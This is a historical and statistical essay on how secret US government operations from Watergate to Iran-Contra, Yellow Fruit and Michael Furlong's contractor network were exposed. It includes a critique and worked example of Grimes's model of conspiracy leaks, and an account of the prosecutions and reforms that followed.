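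The reporting improved in 1986, when a Baltimore Sun story based on interviews with more than two dozen people over 18 months described North as overseeing private intermediaries, including Robert Owen and John Singlaub. The copy in the CIA's files is stamped June 1985, but the story must be from 1986 because it mentions what officials told Congress "last summer". On 25 June 1986, CBS broadcast a programme that described Owen as North's "bagman", according to a later article in The Village Voice. The House had voted for $100 million in contra aid the same day.

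Senator William Cohen, in the Iran-Contra Committees' *Additional Views*, credited the press with first exposing the affair. That is fair for the Iran arms sales, which a Beirut magazine revealed. American reporters had the main facts about the contra operation by August 1985, but it continued for another 14 months. Most of their sources insisted on anonymity, so readers had to weigh unnamed officials' claims against firm denials from the president and his national security adviser. The reporters had no document, plane or bank record that could settle the matter.

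### Complaints inside the government

By the summer of 1986 people close to the network were complaining too. Felix Rodriguez, who dealt with the Salvadoran air force for North, suspected Secord, Clines and Quintero of profiteering at the contras' expense. The Office of Independent Counsel reports that in July he stopped all the network's flights by putting armed guards around its planes. On 8 August he took his complaints to Donald Gregg, Vice President Bush's national security adviser, who repeated them four days later to officials from the CIA, the State Department and the NSC staff. The officials discussed replacing Rodriguez but decided they couldn't. The Enterprise's books later showed that he was right about the profits.

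Charles Allen, the CIA's national intelligence officer closest to the Iran project, inferred the diversion. The Independent Counsel's *Robert M. Gates* describes his reasoning. In late August Ghorbanifar telephoned him, frightened and angry, and said that creditors were chasing him for $15 million and that the American government was to blame for the high price of the HAWK parts. Allen knew from intelligence reports that the Iranians were also upset about the price. He also knew that Secord and Hakim, who were both involved with the contras, were taking over the dealings with Iran through a new contact. He concluded that the profits were probably going to Central America, though he had no direct evidence.

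When Allen brought up the price with North, North told him that Ghorbanifar was a liar and that Allen should stick to the official story that the parts had been expensive to collect. Allen then told his superior, Richard Kerr, who by Allen's account was visibly upset. Kerr later said that he considered Allen someone who "started and put out his own fires", and that he had brought his deputy to the meeting to calm Allen down.

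Kerr still took the matter to Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director. He recalled Gates replying, "God only knows what Ollie is up to." Gates testified that he first heard of a possible diversion on 1 October and did not remember the conversation with Kerr. Walsh did not believe him but had no second witness to it, so he brought no charge.

Allen went to Gates on 1 October, and six days later they met with Casey, who asked for a memo. Allen took a week to write it. The *Iran-Contra Affair* notes that the long memo had only one sentence about the possible diversion, reporting Ghorbanifar's claim that some of the profit had gone to "other projects of the US and of Israel". Poindexter read it on 15 October. About a week later, Allen and a colleague, George Cave, drafted a blunter memo that mentioned Central America and was meant to go to Poindexter under Casey's name. It ended up in the wrong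 outbox and was not found until 25 November, the day Meese announced the diversion.

Allen reported upwards, as a careful official should. His reports reached North, who was running the operation, and senior CIA officials who had little wish to challenge it. Better delivery of his reports would probably have changed little, because Poindexter had approved the diversion himself.

### Roy Furmark's visit to Casey

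Roy Furmark had just left Casey's office when Allen and Gates arrived on 7 October. Furmark was a former legal client of Casey's and a business associate of Adnan Khashoggi, the financier who had advanced money for the arms sales. He told Casey that Khashoggi and two Canadian investors wanted their $10 million back, and that Ghorbanifar was threatening to tell senators about the sales. When Casey suggested that it sounded like an Israeli deal, Furmark told him that North was directing it.

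It isn't clear whether Furmark mentioned the contras that day. He first testified that he had "probably alluded" to Nicaragua, and later that he did not think he had named any country. He certainly raised the diversion with Allen on 22 October.

Casey testified that he called Poindexter on 8 October and advised him to pull the whole story together and make a public statement, according to Time's *Plumbing the CIA's Shadowy Role*. Poindexter refused because he still hoped to get some hostages out. According to Poindexter, Casey advised him a week later to consult the White House counsel. Poindexter did not, because he did not trust the counsel.

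Furmark's threat had a weakness as a means of exposure because the investors wanted to be repaid and could use the secret as leverage only while it stayed secret. Furmark kept proposing another arms sale to raise the money, and North's notebook for 22 October records a talk with the Israeli official Amiram Nir about overcharging Iran on later deliveries to pay off the investors.

Once the magazine had reported the arms sales, the Canadians threatened to sue instead. The diversion was the one secret they could still reveal. On 24 November Casey telephoned North with Furmark in the room and told him, "there's a guy here says you owe him $10 million". North said that the Iranians or the Israelis owed it. Meese announced the diversion the next day.

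### The Navy clerk and the Joint Chiefs

Fifteen years earlier, the Plumbers had uncovered a secret operation, and the White House kept it quiet. In December 1971 the columnist Jack Anderson published details of confidential White House meetings about the war between India and Pakistan. David Young, one of the Plumbers' two managers, helped look for the leaker. Suspicion fell on Charles Radford, a Navy yeoman, or clerk, in the office that connected the NSC with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers.

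Radford denied giving Anderson anything. But during a polygraph examination, he admitted that for about 13 months he had been secretly copying NSC papers for his superiors. He had taken them from bags of documents waiting to be burned and, on a trip abroad, from Henry Kissinger's briefcase. He gave them to the admirals who ran the liaison office, and they passed material to Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Moorer later said he had not known that Radford was stealing papers.

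Nixon learned of this on 21 December 1971 and decided against prosecution. A trial would have embarrassed the military command in wartime and might have revealed the secret diplomacy described in the papers. Nixon kept Moorer in his post and reappointed him the next year. The Navy moved Radford to Oregon. The Moorer-Radford affair reached the newspapers only in January 1974, after the Watergate investigations had drawn attention to the Plumbers' work.

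The White House discovered that officers were spying on the president's staff, but the public didn't learn of it for two years. Young's unit was in no position to push for disclosure, because it had burgled Fielding's office three months before the discovery and needed to keep its own work out of court.

### The Watergate arrests and the Ellsberg trial

Frank Wills, the Watergate guard, nearly missed the burglars. When he first found tape on the door, he pulled it off, thinking workmen had left it there. The burglars found the door locked and taped it again. Wills saw the new tape on a later round and called the police. The officers who came wore plain clothes and drove an unmarked car, so the burglars' lookout across the street did not recognise them in time.

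Angelo Lano, who led the FBI's investigation, recalled in the Grapevine's *Our History* that the bureau then moved quickly. Agents searching the burglars' hotel rooms found two address books. Lano remembered one as Hunt's own, but newspapers reported that week that the books belonged to Barker and Martinez and had Hunt's name in them. Alexander Butterfield, a White House official, told agents that Hunt worked for Charles Colson. The burglars' $100 bills had consecutive serial numbers, and within three days the FBI had traced some of them to Barker's bank in Miami.

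On 22 June 1972 Lano's superior warned the FBI's acting director that it was fairly common knowledge that the White House had a unit called the Plumbers. Even so, the Fielding burglary stayed secret for ten more months. Around the turn of the year the CIA gave the Justice Department copies of the photographs Hunt and Liddy had taken while scouting the building. One showed Fielding's name on a parking space, but the department's lawyers did not grasp what the photographs meant.

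The press kept the story in public view but did not fully expose the operation. On 1 August 1972, the Washington Post reported that a campaign cheque had gone into Barker's account. The banker who had signed the cheque said the FBI had already questioned him three weeks before, according to articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Nixon won re-election in a landslide that November.

The conspirators then began to turn on each other. On 23 March 1973 Judge John Sirica read out a letter in which McCord, who was facing a long sentence, wrote that witnesses had lied at the trial. Lano recalled this happening in February, but McCord dated the letter 19 March. John Dean feared that the White House would make him the scapegoat for the cover-up. In early April he began talking to prosecutors in the hope of immunity, and on 15 April he told them about the Fielding burglary. One of the prosecutors,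 Earl Silbert, reported Dean's disclosure in writing to Henry Petersen at the Justice Department the next day. Petersen told Nixon, who ordered him to leave the matter alone on national security grounds.

That order might have held if Ellsberg had not been on trial in Los Angeles. Prosecutors must tell a defendant about government misconduct that may have tainted the evidence. Petersen and Attorney General Richard Kleindienst urged Nixon to allow the disclosure, and on 25 April he agreed. Judge Matthew Byrne announced the burglary in open court on 27 April and dismissed the case against Ellsberg two weeks later.

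One official date conflicts with this sequence. In *United States v. John D. Ehrlichman*, Wilkey writes that the facts had begun to surface when Ehrlichman testified to a grand jury on 14 March 1973. Dean did not tell the prosecutors about them until a month later, so "March" is almost certainly a mistake for "May".

### The plane crash and the stalled investigations

The Sandinistas were watching for the plane they shot down on 5 October 1986. The Enterprise's crews had been flying more often since August, sometimes in daylight, and the Sandinistas had moved radar and anti-aircraft units to cover the route. On 25 September, a Costa Rican official had already revealed the network's secret airstrip in the country and named the shell company behind it. North assured Poindexter that he was trying to "keep USG fingerprints off this" and began dissolving the company.

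Eugene Hasenfus survived because he was wearing a parachute. Soldiers found papers in the wreckage that linked the flight to Southern Air Transport, the State Department's humanitarian programme and Americans at the Ilopango air base. Hasenfus told his captors that he worked for the CIA and named a "Max Gomez", Rodriguez's alias. He was wrong about his employer, so administration officials could truthfully say that he did not work for the CIA while they lied about what they did know.

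Ordinary law enforcement might have uncovered the rest. Customs agents traced the plane's purchase to Southern Air Transport and served the company with a broad subpoena. According to the *Iran-Contra Affair*, a full investigation would have found that the Enterprise's Swiss accounts paid for both the contra and the Iran flights. In May 1986, a crew returning from the Tehran mission stopped in Europe to load weapons for the contras, and a single bank transfer paid for both jobs.

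North and Poindexter tried to slow the inquiries. On 8 October North told Oliver Revell, a senior FBI official, that Southern Air Transport was flying arms to Iran and that an investigation would expose those flights. Revell still obtained authority for a formal investigation two days later. Customs narrowed its inquiry after a similar call.

At the end of October Poindexter asked Meese for a delay. Meese had a deputy ask the FBI director, William Webster, to postpone all non-urgent work on the airline for ten days because of "sensitive hostage negotiations", but the pause lasted longer. The Iran-Contra Committees counted seven criminal investigations that North and Poindexter had interfered with, according to NZPA-AP's *‘Poindexter, North interfered with investigations’*.

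On 17 October, most Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee asked Meese to seek an independent counsel to investigate North, Casey and Poindexter. The Justice Department had 30 days to respond and began by asking other offices what cases they had. The FBI supplied nothing before the court appointed Walsh in December. Customs sent a letter that left out North's requests to narrow its subpoenas.

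### The report in Beirut and the memo in North's office

The Iran story came out of a struggle between rival factions in Tehran. Leaflets about McFarlane's visit had circulated there in mid-October, and *Al-Shiraa* printed the story on 3 November. The next day Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, publicly confirmed the visit. North and Poindexter could ask American investigators to hold back for the hostages' sake, but they had no such influence over the Iranian factions.

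The diversion stayed secret for three more weeks, then came out during Meese's inquiry into the 1985 HAWK shipment. The Independent Counsel's *Edwin Meese III* concludes that Meese was trying more to build a defence for Reagan than to find the truth, and he relied only on trusted political appointees.

William Bradford Reynolds and John Richardson went through North's files on 22 November. They found a memo that set aside $12 million from the missile sales for the contras, and told Meese about it over lunch. Walsh describes the memo as undated and apparently from early April 1986. The Tower Commission dated it 4 April, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

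North had been shredding papers for weeks, but he had also told others about the diversion. After the failed trip to Tehran, he told McFarlane about it to console him. Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Armitage recalled North saying in November 1986 that all would be fine once everyone knew the ayatollah was helping the contras. When Meese questioned him on 23 November, North confirmed the diversion and said that if it did not come out, the only other problem was the HAWK shipment.

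Watergate seems to have influenced the administration's response. Donald Regan, Reagan's chief of staff, testified that he and others feared a repeat, with calls for impeachment. Meese told North that he wanted nothing anyone could call a cover-up. Three days after his aides found the memo, Meese announced the diversion, which implicated North and Poindexter. At the same press conference, however, he repeated the false claim that Reagan had not known about the HAWK shipment until February 1986, which kept the president's earlier knowledge secret.

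### How long each operation stayed hidden

The dates below run from the first known act to the disclosure that made denial impossible or led directly to the operation's end. For the contra operation, they start with the full ban, although North had begun helping the rebels a few months earlier.

| Operation | Start | Exposure | Months hidden | Trigger | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military spying on the NSC | Late 1970 | January 1974 | About 38 (the White House knew after about 13) | Press reports during the Watergate investigations | Insider |
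| Fielding burglary | 3 September 1971 | 27 April 1973 | About 20 | Dean told prosecutors, and the judge in Ellsberg's trial announced it | Insider |
| Watergate bugging | Late May 1972 | 17 June 1972 | Less than 1 | A guard noticed tape on a door | Accident |
| Contra supply | 12 October 1984 | 5 October 1986 | About 24 | Sandinista soldiers shot down a plane | Accident |
| Iran arms sales | 20 August 1985 | 3 November 1986 | About 15 | *Al-Shiraa* reported McFarlane's trip | Foreign source |
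| The diversion | Between late 1985 and February 1986 | 25 November 1986 | 9 to 12 | Meese's aides found a memo while looking into the HAWK shipment | Accident |

Some of these labels are debatable. The crash was an accident only from the Enterprise's point of view, since the Sandinistas meant to hit the plane. The contra figure would fall to about eight months if the Associated Press story of June 1985 counted as exposure. An aggrieved partner came close to exposing the Iran sales, but *Al-Shiraa* published first. No routine audit exposed any of the six operations.

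Whether an operation had to be repeated also affected how it was exposed. The Fielding burglary was over in one night and left no continuing activity to notice, so its exposure depended on somebody talking. The Watergate burglars had to return to a guarded building, and the contra network had to keep sending large planes over hostile territory, so they risked being caught on each trip.

### Records the participants could not control

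At first, Dean's account of the Watergate cover-up was his word against Nixon's. In June 1973 he told the Senate's Watergate committee that he suspected Nixon had recorded one of their conversations. The committee's staff asked Butterfield, who had pointed the FBI to Colson a year earlier, about this. He confirmed that the White House had a taping system, and said so on television on 16 July. Since February 1971, microphones in the Oval Office had switched on automatically whenever someone spoke, and even close aides such as Dean and Ehrlichman hadn't known. Nixon knew but had kept the tapes, and within days investigators were demanding them.

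North and Poindexter deleted computer messages without realizing that the system's back-up tapes still held copies. North told Congress he had believed that pressing "delete" erased a message for good. Investigators recovered the messages and could read what the two men had written at the time. The Tower Commission quoted them at length in February 1987.

The Enterprise's bank records could not be shredded, but Hakim could delay their release. The Swiss agreed to hand them over in February 1987, but he and Ghorbanifar appealed in two courts, and both rejected the appeals as frivolous. Walsh's office got the records that November, after Congress had finished its hearings. Until then, the Office of Independent Counsel explains, Swiss secrecy law also prevented Walsh's staff from interviewing Willard Zucker, who had managed the accounts.

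Rather than wait for the Swiss records, Congress gave Hakim immunity in return for his own copies, parts of which he had falsified. According to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, his version dated the partners' matching withdrawals of February 1986 a year apart, which hid the fact that they had split the money equally. The Swiss records made such changes easier to catch because the bank and Zucker's firm had recorded the transactions as they happened.

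Investigators learned of some evidence only because a witness knew about it. Fawn Hall told prosecutors that North had kept detailed daily notebooks and that she had seen them in his lawyer's office. North withheld them by invoking his right against self-incrimination. Walsh obtained copies only in April 1989, when North testified at his own trial and the judge ruled that he had waived that right by doing so.

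Officials' private notes were useful partly because investigators could compare them. At a meeting on 24 November 1986, Meese made a false statement about Reagan, which Regan and Weinberger each wrote down. Shultz complained afterwards about people "rearranging the record", and his assistant noted the complaint. Six years later Meese said he could not remember making the statement, but the notes left little doubt that he had.

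Investigators had less success with Israel, which would not let its citizens testify and supplied written chronologies instead. When David Kimche, the Israeli official who had first proposed the sales to McFarlane, visited the United States, Walsh subpoenaed him but withdrew the subpoena after the State Department intervened. The Israeli shipments of 1985 therefore remain less well documented than the American sales of 1986.

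## What other cases and a statistical model say about detection

The Fielding burglary and the contra supply network each came out within about two years. Cases like these can make exposure look almost certain, because operations that stayed secret are missing from the historical record. Six operations from the Nixon and Reagan years have known exposure dates. They would be 86 percent of the total if there had been seven such operations and 10 percent if there had been sixty, but the record of them would look the same either way.

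Collecting more scandals can't solve this selection problem, because each one added is also a secret that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, credits fellow philosopher David Coady with the point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still perfectly kept, however many there are. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares ignoring this problem to believing that all toupees look bad because the good ones go unnoticed.

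The same problem affects what the known cases suggest about timing. The military's spying on the NSC stayed hidden the longest of the six, and it might still be unknown if the Watergate investigations had not exposed it.

Coady also argues that an exposed conspiracy has not necessarily failed, since many need secrecy only for a while. The contra network fits this well, because it had helped supply the rebels for two years by the time it lost a plane in October 1986. Congress released $100 million in new aid 12 days after the loss.

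Operations can also be exposed through complaints from inside the government. The Army's Yellow Fruit unit and Michael Furlong's contractor network both spent Defense Department money, and both came under scrutiny after such a complaint.

### Yellow Fruit, 1983

After the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, the Army set up several secret units for special operations and spying. According to Time's *The Secret Army*, one of them, Yellow Fruit, was responsible for keeping the others secret. One team in Honduras had hidden a military satellite dish poorly, under a plastic garbage bag, so Yellow Fruit flew in a large commercial dish to help the team pass for rich tourists.

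The unit operated behind a company, Business Security International, in an office suite in Annandale, Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon. The entry on *Dale Duncan* in LittleSis, a public database of influential people and their connections, says the Army ordered Lieutenant Colonel Duncan to set up the cover organisation in spring 1983. Because the Army created and funded Yellow Fruit, the unit was not a parallel apparatus in the full sense, but the Army had freed it from ordinary accounting. In a related case in 1985, a military judge said the Army had done this on purpose, "to cut off the ability to find the money", and acquitted the sergeant accused of misspending it.

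Duncan started the inquiry that ruined him when he asked his office manager, William Golden, to audit the company's books in August 1983, before leaving for Europe. LittleSis' *William Golden* quotes an appeals court's account of what happened next. Golden noticed what he took to be irregularities in Duncan's spending and obtained Duncan's American Express records without his consent. He did not seek a subpoena, partly because that might have endangered the unit's cover. Golden testified that a government agent had presented himself to American Express as a Defense Department investigator, but an Army investigator said the agent had got the records through a girlfriend who worked there.

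Two members of the unit then complained that Duncan was using phony receipts to cover nearly $90,000 in missing funds. Colonel James Longhofer, who had previously run the Army's special operations office, received the complaint and concluded that the accusers could not prove it. The matter might have ended there, but Colonel Jerry King, whose secret intelligence unit had been feuding with Longhofer's people, sent the accusers to more senior officers. Time reported that King later boasted that he had "blown the whistle".

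The Army disbanded Yellow Fruit in December 1983. Parts of the story were public by August 1985, when *Intelligence Officer Sues Army Over Probes* (Murphy, 1985) reported that Duncan was suing the Army and American Express over the card records. Duncan said that an earlier inquiry had cleared him and that his superiors had approved all his covert work. An Army court convicted him in 1986 of financial and security offences. Time reports a seven-year sentence, while *Pentagon Linking Secret Army Unit to Contra Money* (Gerth, 1987) reports ten years. Longhofer also faced a court-martial, partly for failing to investigate Duncan properly. According to LittleSis' *Yellow Fruit*, investigators found no basis for other charges against Duncan involving prostitution, drugs and wiretapping.

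The Army examined the unit's finances for two years but still missed a Swiss bank account. It learned of the account only when CBS News reported on it in April 1987, more than three years after an audit of one officer's expenses had closed the unit down. A Pentagon official told Gerth that Golden, one of the people who had signed for the account, had mentioned it to officials only very recently. The official said the evidence suggested that North and Secord had been able to use the account after the unit closed. The Pentagon did not know whether any government money had passed through it.

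### Michael Furlong's contractors, 2009–2010

Michael Furlong was a civilian Air Force employee who had run military propaganda programmes in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq. Officially he worked on strategic communications for US Central Command. In 2009 he set up a network of private contractors, many of them former CIA and special forces men, to collect intelligence on militants in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Some of the intelligence went to senior generals, and the military used some of it for strikes.

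The cover was a real contract. According to CBS News' *Pentagon Probing Alleged Spy Operations*, Furlong directed a Defense Department contract to gather information about the region that military units could share. An official said the department shut down part of the contract after military officers suspected him of using the money for an off-the-books spy operation. Reading local newspapers and talking to tribal elders would plausibly count as gathering information, but tracking individual militants is much closer to spying, which American policy did not allow contractors to do.

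Furlong's men were duplicating the CIA's work, and the agency filed a complaint, according to CorpWatch's *Afghanistan Spy Contract Goes Sour for Pentagon*. The New York Times published the story in March 2010. That October, a Pentagon inquiry concluded that the network was unauthorised and that Furlong had "deliberately misled" senior generals about it (Mazzetti, 2010, *Inquiry Finds U.S. Official Set Up Spy Ring in Asia*). Furlong replied that several senior officers in Afghanistan had approved his work and that he had misled nobody.

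No court tested either account. Furlong and his boss, Mark Johnson, resigned in the summer of 2011 after the Air Force inspector general told them to expect official censure. Furlong wrote in his resignation letter, which Arab News quoted, that 17 months of investigation had found no crime, although two inquiries were still open.

Publicity did not immediately stop the spying either. Officials said in March 2010 that they were ending the programme, but The New York Times found it still in use two months later (Doig 2010, *US Still Depends on Private Spies in Pakistan*). If commanders found the network's reports useful, they had a reason to keep it going whatever its legal status, and perhaps a reason not to ask about it earlier.

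In both cases a rival organisation took up the complaint. King wanted to hurt Longhofer's units, and the CIA wanted to protect its own territory. The officials who raised concerns about North had no such ally, and their warnings went to people who supported him. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an operation is easier to uncover when it competes with a powerful agency than when that agency's leaders want it to succeed.

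Furlong needed a contract and Duncan needed receipts, so other officials also had records of the money to check, whereas nobody in the government audited the Enterprise.

### Grimes's model of how secrets fail

David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, tried to estimate how quickly conspiracies come out. He wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked Moon landing could not have stayed secret. The model that Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed covers only leaks by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental, and assumes that a single leak is enough to end the secret. Its formula is:

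L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of leaking it in a year, and t is the number of years. The chance that nobody leaks in a year is (1 − p)^N, so φ is the chance that at least one person does. The model treats φ as a constant yearly rate of leaks, so the chance that the secret lasts t years is e^(−φt), and L is the chance that it leaks within that time.

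Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. He assumed each scandal had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, and solved for p.

| Case | People counted | Years hidden | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
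| Unsound forensic work at the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest figure, about four in a million, for his main results. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak had known of a faked landing, the chance of exposure would have passed 95 percent in under four years.

Grimes chose low estimates of p to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For PRISM he counted the agency's whole staff, though far fewer people can have known about the programme. If only 300 had known, his estimate of p would be 100 times higher. This caution helps his argument about the Moon landing, because a hoax that would fail even with unusually discreet participants would also fail with ordinary ones. For a small group, though, the same low figure makes the secret look almost perfectly safe. Grimes thought p was probably much higher for most conspiracies, and pointed to how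 quickly Watergate came out.

### Errors and objections

Within days of the article's publication, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant rate of leaks in cases where the number of conspirators fell over time. As a result, some of his curves showed a falling chance that a secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the changing yearly rates over the whole period. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

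Other commenters objected that three cases were far too few, especially since one gave a rate more than 50 times as high as the others. The journal's handling editor answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a reasonable defence of his conclusion about enormous hoaxes, but it doesn't help much with a group of 50.

The corrected formula still has an odd limit. Because φ can never exceed one, the modeled chance of exposure in the first year is at most 63 percent, and it takes about three years to reach 95 percent, even if millions of people know. This hardly matters at the low rates Grimes used for small groups.

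Hagen gives the fullest critique of the model. Grimes fitted it only to conspiracies that were exposed, which he admitted could make his estimates of p too high. He also counted whole institutions, which makes the estimates too low, and nobody knows which error is larger. Hagen also objects that Grimes dated the Tuskegee deception from 1947, when he thought the study became unethical, instead of from 1932, when it began. With 40 years instead of 25, the same calculation gives a p of about 2.6 in a million, lower than any of Grimes's estimates.

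M Dentith, whose criticism Hagen discusses, noted that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, for example, discovered and revealed PRISM's surveillance. Hagen replies that the whistleblowers at least worked inside the institutions, but agrees that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its staff could have found out.

The assumption that one leak ends a secret is harder to defend. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to huge amounts of data, and two of the agency's employees also raised alarms before Snowden. Snowden added documentary proof. The contra network survived for 16 months after newspapers first named North. A model of leaks therefore measures how soon somebody talks, and it may take much longer for anyone with the power to act to believe it.

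People's willingness to talk also changes. McCord and Dean came forward when they feared for themselves. A constant yearly rate can't capture this, because one arrest may suddenly make several people more likely to confess.

### A worked example

The model still helps show which assumptions matter. The figures below are for an operation that 50 people know about and that runs for two years, roughly like the contra network. They are illustrative, not estimates of any real operation's risk.

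At rates this low, the total risk of exposure is roughly the sum of each person's risk. Fifty people over two years make 100 person-years, so at 4.09 leaks per million person-years the chance of exposure is about 0.04 percent. Grimes's highest rate gives only 2.4 percent.

For an even chance of exposure, the rate would have to be about 0.7 percent per person per year, about 1,700 times Grimes's main estimate. (His exact formula, which does not simply add the risks, requires about 0.85 percent.) Such a rate isn't far-fetched. If about ten people knew of the Fielding burglary during the 20 months it stayed hidden, Grimes's method gives roughly 5 percent per person per year. But the burglary was chosen because it was exposed, so this figure has the same selection problem as Grimes's own estimate.

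At 0.7 percent, a group of five would have about a 7 percent chance of exposure over the two years, compared with 50 percent for the larger group.

This formula leaves out events that can expose an operation without an insider talking. For example, soldiers may shoot down a plane, or an unpaid creditor may threaten to go public. Suppose such events expose the operation once every five years on average, however many people know about it. The formula then becomes L = 1 − e^(−(Np + 0.2)t), where 0.2 is the added yearly rate.

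| Leak rate per person per year | Added yearly rate | Exposed within two years, 50 people | Exposed within two years, 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million | None | 0.04 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 0.7 percent | None | 50 percent | 7 percent |
| 4.09 in a million | 0.2 | 33 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.7 percent | 0.2 | 66 percent | 37 percent |

With the added risk, cutting the group from 50 people to five lowers the chance of exposure from 66 percent to 37 percent, which no longer makes the operation nearly safe. Most of the remaining risk doesn't depend on the participants' loyalty or discretion. If they are as discreet as Grimes assumed, the size of the group makes almost no difference. The same would hold if AI systems allowed a smaller team to do the work.

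The added risk varies with what the operation does. If each supply flight had a 1 percent chance of ending in a crash that exposed the network, the chance of exposure over 50 flights would be about 40 percent. Flying more often, as the Enterprise did in its last two months, raises the risk even if nobody new learns the secret.

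## Prosecutions, new laws and how they have held

Nixon's chief of staff, domestic adviser and former attorney general went to prison over Watergate. The only person imprisoned in Iran-Contra was Thomas Clines, who had bought weapons for the Enterprise and was convicted of tax offences. After each scandal, Congress passed laws to make a repeat harder. One of the most important of these laws has since lapsed, and the Trump administration is disputing others in court.

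### Prison terms after Watergate

The two men who planned the burglaries served longer than the officials above them. Liddy, who refused to cooperate with prosecutors, would have served even longer if President Jimmy Carter had not shortened his sentence in 1977.

| Person | Main offence | Time served |
|---|---|---|
| Liddy | Both burglaries | About 52 months |
| Hunt | Watergate burglary | About 33 months |
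| Mitchell | Cover-up | 19 months |
| Haldeman | Cover-up | 18 months |
| Ehrlichman | Cover-up and Fielding burglary | 18 months |
| Colson | Obstructing justice in Ellsberg's case | 7 months |
| Krogh | Fielding burglary | 4½ months |
| Dean | Cover-up | 4 months |

David Young, who had run the Plumbers with Krogh, testified under immunity and never faced charges. Nixon was never charged either. In September 1974, a month after Nixon resigned, his successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him for any federal crimes he might have committed as president.

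The cover-up trial also set a precedent. No statute made it a crime for White House officials to manipulate the CIA for political reasons, so prosecutors charged Haldeman, Ehrlichman and Mitchell with conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by trying to get the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Independent Counsel Walsh later pointed out that the appeals court accepted this as fraud although nobody suggested that the three men wanted to enrich themselves. He built his central charge against North and Poindexter on the same theory.

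### What became of the Iran-Contra cases

Walsh charged 14 people. Most of them pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but few of the officials' convictions lasted.

| Outcome | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Prison | Clines |
| Probation | Secord, Hakim, Channell and Miller |
| Appeals court overturned the conviction | North and Poindexter |
| Case collapsed over classified information | Fernandez |
| Pardon after a guilty plea or verdict | McFarlane, Abrams, Fiers and George |
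| Pardon before trial | Weinberger and Clarridge |

North and Poindexter won their appeals because Congress had granted them immunity in 1987 to compel their testimony. The Fifth Amendment lets witnesses refuse to incriminate themselves, but Congress can make them testify by granting immunity. Prosecutors then can't use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. They can still bring charges if they prove that all their evidence came from other sources.

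The Iran-Contra Committees wanted answers quickly and gave Oliver North and John Poindexter immunity for their testimony, although independent counsel Lawrence Walsh had asked them to wait. Millions of people watched North testify on television in July 1987. Walsh's staff had sealed the evidence they already held, and his trial team avoided news of the hearings. These steps shielded the prosecutors from the immunized testimony, but many of their witnesses had watched North testify.

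In May 1989 a jury found North guilty of tampering with and shredding documents, taking an illegal gratuity and helping to obstruct Congress. In July 1990 the D.C. Circuit set the verdict aside. It held that North's testimony could taint a witness's evidence merely by refreshing or shaping the witness's memory, and it told the trial judge to check the evidence line by line. At a hearing in September 1991, McFarlane said that North's testimony had affected his own, and Walsh dropped the case. Poindexter, whom a jury had convicted on five felony counts, won his appeal on the same issue two months later.

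John Dean's case might have raised the same problem in Watergate, because he had also testified on television with immunity. But he pleaded guilty in October 1973, before any court had to decide what evidence prosecutors could use. The immunity deals of 1987 gave the public a detailed account of Iran-Contra within a year, but they also left two of the men most responsible without convictions.

### Classified evidence and the 1992 pardons

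Defendants who have handled secrets can threaten to reveal them at trial. Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980 to keep such threats from ending cases. The defence tells the judge in advance which secrets it needs, the judge decides which are relevant, and the government can offer a summary instead. But if the judge finds the summary inadequate, the attorney general can refuse to release the original, and the judge can then dismiss the charge.

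In North's case the attorney general belonged to the administration under investigation. The Justice Department had filed a brief supporting North's attempt to have the conspiracy charge dismissed, which Judge Gesell called "unprecedented". Gesell kept the charge and found "solid proof and ample probable cause" for every count in the indictment. The administration then refused to declassify what Walsh described as a small amount of information. Walsh could not appeal, so in January 1989 he dropped the conspiracy count and a related charge of stealing the profits from the missile sales.

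The Bush administration also refused to release classified material in the case of Joseph Fernandez, the CIA's station chief in Costa Rica, and four counts of obstruction and false statements were dismissed before a jury could decide them. Walsh thought the material withheld in North's case was classified but no longer secret. Withholding it does not prove bad faith, because official confirmation can harm relations with a foreign government even when newspapers have already printed the facts. But nobody outside the administration could overrule its decision.

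On 24 December 1992, after losing his bid for re-election, Bush ended most of the remaining cases by pardoning Weinberger, whose trial was 12 days away, and five others. He complained of "the criminalization of policy differences", but the charges against all six men concerned lying to Congress or investigators, or withholding information from them. His objection would have been fair if they had been charged simply with breaking the Boland Amendment, which was ambiguous and carried no criminal penalty.

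Bush also had a personal interest in the matter. According to Independent Counsel Walsh, Weinberger's lawyers had indicated that they would call Bush as a witness, and Walsh's office had learned only that month about a diary Bush had failed to hand over.

### The reforms after Watergate

Congress had spent much of the 1970s trying to fix what Watergate and the intelligence scandals had revealed.

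| Weakness | Reform | What happened in 1984–1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents could deny knowing about covert operations | Findings, from 1974 | Reagan signed none for the contra network, and none for the 1985 missile shipments until afterwards |
| Congress had no permanent intelligence committees | A Senate committee in 1976 and a House committee in 1977 | Administration officials misled both |
| Presidents owned their papers | Presidential Records Act, 1978 | North and Poindexter destroyed records anyway |
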